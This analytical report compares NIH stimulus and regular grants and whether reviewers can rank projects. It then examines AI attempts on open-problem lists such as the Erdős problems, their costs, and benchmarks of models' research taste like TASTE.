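| | Stimulus grants | Regular grants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 165 | 458 |
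| Median funding | $1.03 million | $1.87 million |
| Median duration | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Papers per grant by May 2014 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.15 | 2.03 |

Citation impact here is adjusted for each paper's subject, type and year. The small difference in impact per dollar could easily be due to chance. But comparing grants per dollar favours small grants if the first dollars of a grant achieve more than the last. The stimulus grants were 45 per cent smaller and produced 29 per cent fewer papers each, which could happen even if their projects were somewhat worse.

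Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, used a much larger sample of 2,790 stimulus projects and 9,866 regular ones from across NIH. They compared only projects that had responded to the same calls for proposals, and measured impact by citations to each project's most cited paper. The stimulus projects received 9.9 per cent fewer citations per project and 13.8 per cent fewer per dollar. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, though no more likely to produce nothing.

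Sample size might explain the disagreement. Impact per dollar varied so much within each of Danthi and colleagues' groups that a sample of 165 stimulus grants was very unlikely to reveal a difference of 14 per cent. The type of grant does not explain the disagreement, because Park and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from R01 grants, the only kind Danthi and colleagues studied.

Park and colleagues also found that the gap almost disappeared after they adjusted for project features such as team size, budget and the investigators' recent funding. They suggest that NIH may use such features to recognize good projects. However, they measured team size by counting the people named on each project's papers. A project that went badly would have fewer papers and therefore fewer named people, so adjusting for team size may have hidden a real difference in quality. Inexperience does not explain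 the gap, because the stimulus projects were more likely to include someone who had held an NIH grant before.

A third study looked at NIH grants to small businesses. Gowder reports that 19 awards funded by the stimulus did about as well on most measures as 479 regular awards, but 19 is too few to detect a modest difference.

Even the larger gap is much smaller than the queue model would predict for a very unequal list of problems. The stimulus projects enlarged Park and colleagues' sample by 28 per cent. If γ were 2 and reviewers had ranked the projects perfectly, the added projects would have been worth 47 per cent as much as the regular ones. But they received about 90 per cent as many citations each, which corresponds to a γ of about 11. Either biomedical projects differ little in value, which is hard to believe given how unequal citations are, or reviewers cannot rank them accurately.

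### How well reviewers can rank projects

In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that grants with better review scores tended to be more productive. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top fifth of applications, because NIH now rarely funds anything lower.

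Within this group, the scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these projects, a project in the more cited half would have had a 58 per cent chance of being funded. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent received no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could let reviewers pick the top fifth of applications and then choose among them by lottery.

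Their figures also show why a lottery might do worse than choosing by score. Each percentile point lower in the ranking went with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so grants ten points apart differed by about 96, a large gap when half of all the grants received fewer than 128. Scores that barely predict how a single project will turn out can still help predict the average of several thousand, which is what matters when an agency expands. Some of the gap may be spurious, however. Fang and colleagues point out that citation rates rose over the period while NIH became more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

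Budgets may explain why studies of review scores disagree. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* examined 6,873 grants that led to 62,468 papers. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more papers in the most-cited 10 per cent of their field, but they also had larger budgets. The number of such papers per million dollars was unrelated to the score. An agency that funded more projects would therefore get fewer highly cited papers per project, but perhaps not fewer per dollar.

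Grant reviewers score applicants and their methods as well as the choice of problem, so a project with an excellent problem can miss the cut-off because its team is weak. The stimulus grants therefore show how much value an agency loses by funding projects further down its list, but not how much of that loss comes from worse problems.

### AI attempts on lists of open problems

AI companies and mathematicians have recently tried something similar by giving models long lists of unsolved problems. The best-known list contains questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the 1,105 problems listed on 31 October 2025 were open.

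Google DeepMind gave its Gemini model 700 problems that the website listed as open, and the model produced 212 candidate solutions (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Human experts found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 dealt with the problem in a meaningful way. Someone had already published a solution for eight of those 13, and the other five seemed to be new. None of the five was significant enough to justify a paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

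Even the count of five is uncertain. Feng and colleagues had already reclassified one solution as a rediscovery, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and some of the 700 were not really open.

Other records suggest that this is common. *From Solvers to Research* also tabulates AI work on Erdős problems. In about half of the cases where the AI had no significant human help, comparable work already existed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 had appeared in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team.

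Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, took their problems from research papers. For each problem, one copy of a model looked for a proof and another checked its arguments, over two or four rounds. The system attempted about 3,800 problems and solved an estimated 214.

| Source of problems | Attempted | Promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 |
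| Papers from the STOC 2026 conference | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier papers from leading theory conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 |

The low figure of four for papers from STOC, a top conference in theoretical computer science, does not show that their problems were much harder. It includes only solutions that the papers' authors confirmed, while the other three figures are estimates based partly on a language model's judgement. Zámečník and colleagues also used different models and amounts of computing for different collections.

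Many of these questions came from recent papers, so few people may have tried to answer them. Some answers are still useful to specialists, such as an algorithm that detects a hidden pattern in data using almost the least memory possible. Some of the original authors plan to add the new results to their papers.

### More valuable problems cost more

The long lists include many minor questions, so they cannot show how AI does on the most valuable ones. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore chose 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human who settled it could publish the result in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them.

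Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. Since about 3 per cent of Astra's attempts succeeded, each solution cost roughly $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom consider that modest for an important result.

Further solutions were more expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom kept trying with Astra, often with larger budgets, and had settled a total of five conjectures after spending more than $220,000. The original run cost about $20,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, nearly seven times as much as each of the first two. This exaggerates the increase, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again, and because Astra had already disproved one of the three in the original run, though at a cost of $405, which was over the limit. Still, Astra made 172 attempts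 at 56 of the remaining conjectures and settled none.

These results are consistent with the effort needed rising steeply from one problem to the next, but they do not show that value falls at the same rate. One of the solutions that took more effort disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open.

A problem's fame is also an unreliable measure of its value. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is famous, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

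### Whether AI narrows the choice of topics

A list of clearly stated problems is easy to give to thousands of copies of an AI, so AI may draw researchers towards subjects that have such lists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that report fully resolving an open problem with substantial help from AI. The problems in those papers overlap considerably with online collections, most visibly the Erdős list. Erdős worked mainly on number theory and combinatorics, and much of mathematics has no comparable list.

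The need to check answers also favours some topics. Some benchmarks of open problems accept only answers that a computer can test directly, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this rules out the vast majority of open problems, which call for a general proof. Their own method covers far more, but it is limited to conjectures they can state using Lean's existing library of definitions. They also acknowledge a bias towards subjects that Erdős and Bloom liked. Seven of their 68 problems are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum.

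This shows what people ask AI to work on, not that mathematicians as a whole now study fewer topics. If the listed problems would otherwise have gone unsolved, working on them takes little away from other subjects. The loss would be greater if mathematicians dropped more important questions for problems that suit AI.

### Stronger models make better problems feasible

The queue model treats the effort each problem needs as fixed, but a better AI model may solve a valuable problem that a weaker one could not solve with any realistic amount of effort. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the four weaker models failed in all 272 of their attempts, while Astra settled two conjectures in 68 attempts. So although running more copies moves an operator down the list of problems, replacing them with better ones can move it up.

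The clearest examples come from November 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Alpöge had released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The two proofs show that the permanent of a matrix cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Whether it could had been an open question since the late 1970s.

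Mathematicians had always considered these problems among the most valuable in their fields, so AI does not work only on less valuable ones. Extra effort on the most valuable problems can still have diminishing returns. Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within a day of each other, and the second proof added much less than it would have if the question had still been open. Solving the best problems also leaves fewer of them, an effect called fishing out.

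Solving research problems can raise new ones to replace them. Zámečník and colleagues extracted 420 open problems from the papers accepted to a single conference, and 1,600 from recently posted papers in two fields. If the number of problems at every level of value grew in proportion to the workforce, the average value of the problems people worked on would not fall, just as researcher quality is not diluted when the pool of candidates grows in proportion to the workforce.

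We don't know whether new problems are as good as old ones. The open questions at the end of a paper are often small extensions of its result. The Erdős list had almost as many open problems in August 2026 as ten months earlier, but this was partly because people kept adding questions Erdős had asked decades ago, so the list is not a good guide to new problems. Important new questions may also depend on people understanding AI's results, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that the work of understanding the solutions they report has only begun.

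### Choosing which problems to work on

Finding a good question can be harder than answering it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding the right intermediate statements in his work is often much harder than proving them. A model that picks the right experiments also learns more from the same computing budget, as *TastyBench* argues.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill most directly. Models chose between proposals for AI safety research that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to research questions. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

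The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed in 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and hardly any model did clearly better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

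Part of the problem may be how models compare proposals that answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. They think future models could close the gap with people.

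The test may also understate what people and models can do. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers' preferences could be wrong too, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which worked.

A difference of 17 percentage points could matter a great deal. If the scores and the logarithm of a proposal's value follow bell curves, the model's 60 per cent agreement corresponds to a selection accuracy of about 0.31, and the human researchers' 77 per cent to about 0.75. Suppose an operator can pursue only the best 1 per cent of a large set of proposals, whose values are lognormal with a σ of 1 and average 1. Proposals chosen with the model's accuracy would be worth 2.2 on average, and those chosen with the human researchers'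 accuracy would be worth 5.7. The same amount of research would then be worth about 2.6 times as much with human judgement. This calculation treats the experts' preferences as the true value of each proposal, and it probably overstates both accuracies because Baig and colleagues removed the closest pairs.

Models also did badly on *TastyBench*, which tests whether they can predict which of two papers will gather citations faster. Its researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of how well a problem was chosen, because a paper can attract them quickly for reasons unrelated to its importance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, using conference reviewers' soundness scores. Judging whether a method is sound is only part of choosing a problem, since a sound project may not be worth doing.

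Poor judgement matters less when a benchmark can score every attempt, as in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. *TASTE* covers research that has no such score. An operator who ran a million copies of a model on such research would still have to decide what the copies should work on, and for now experienced people seem to be better at that than models.
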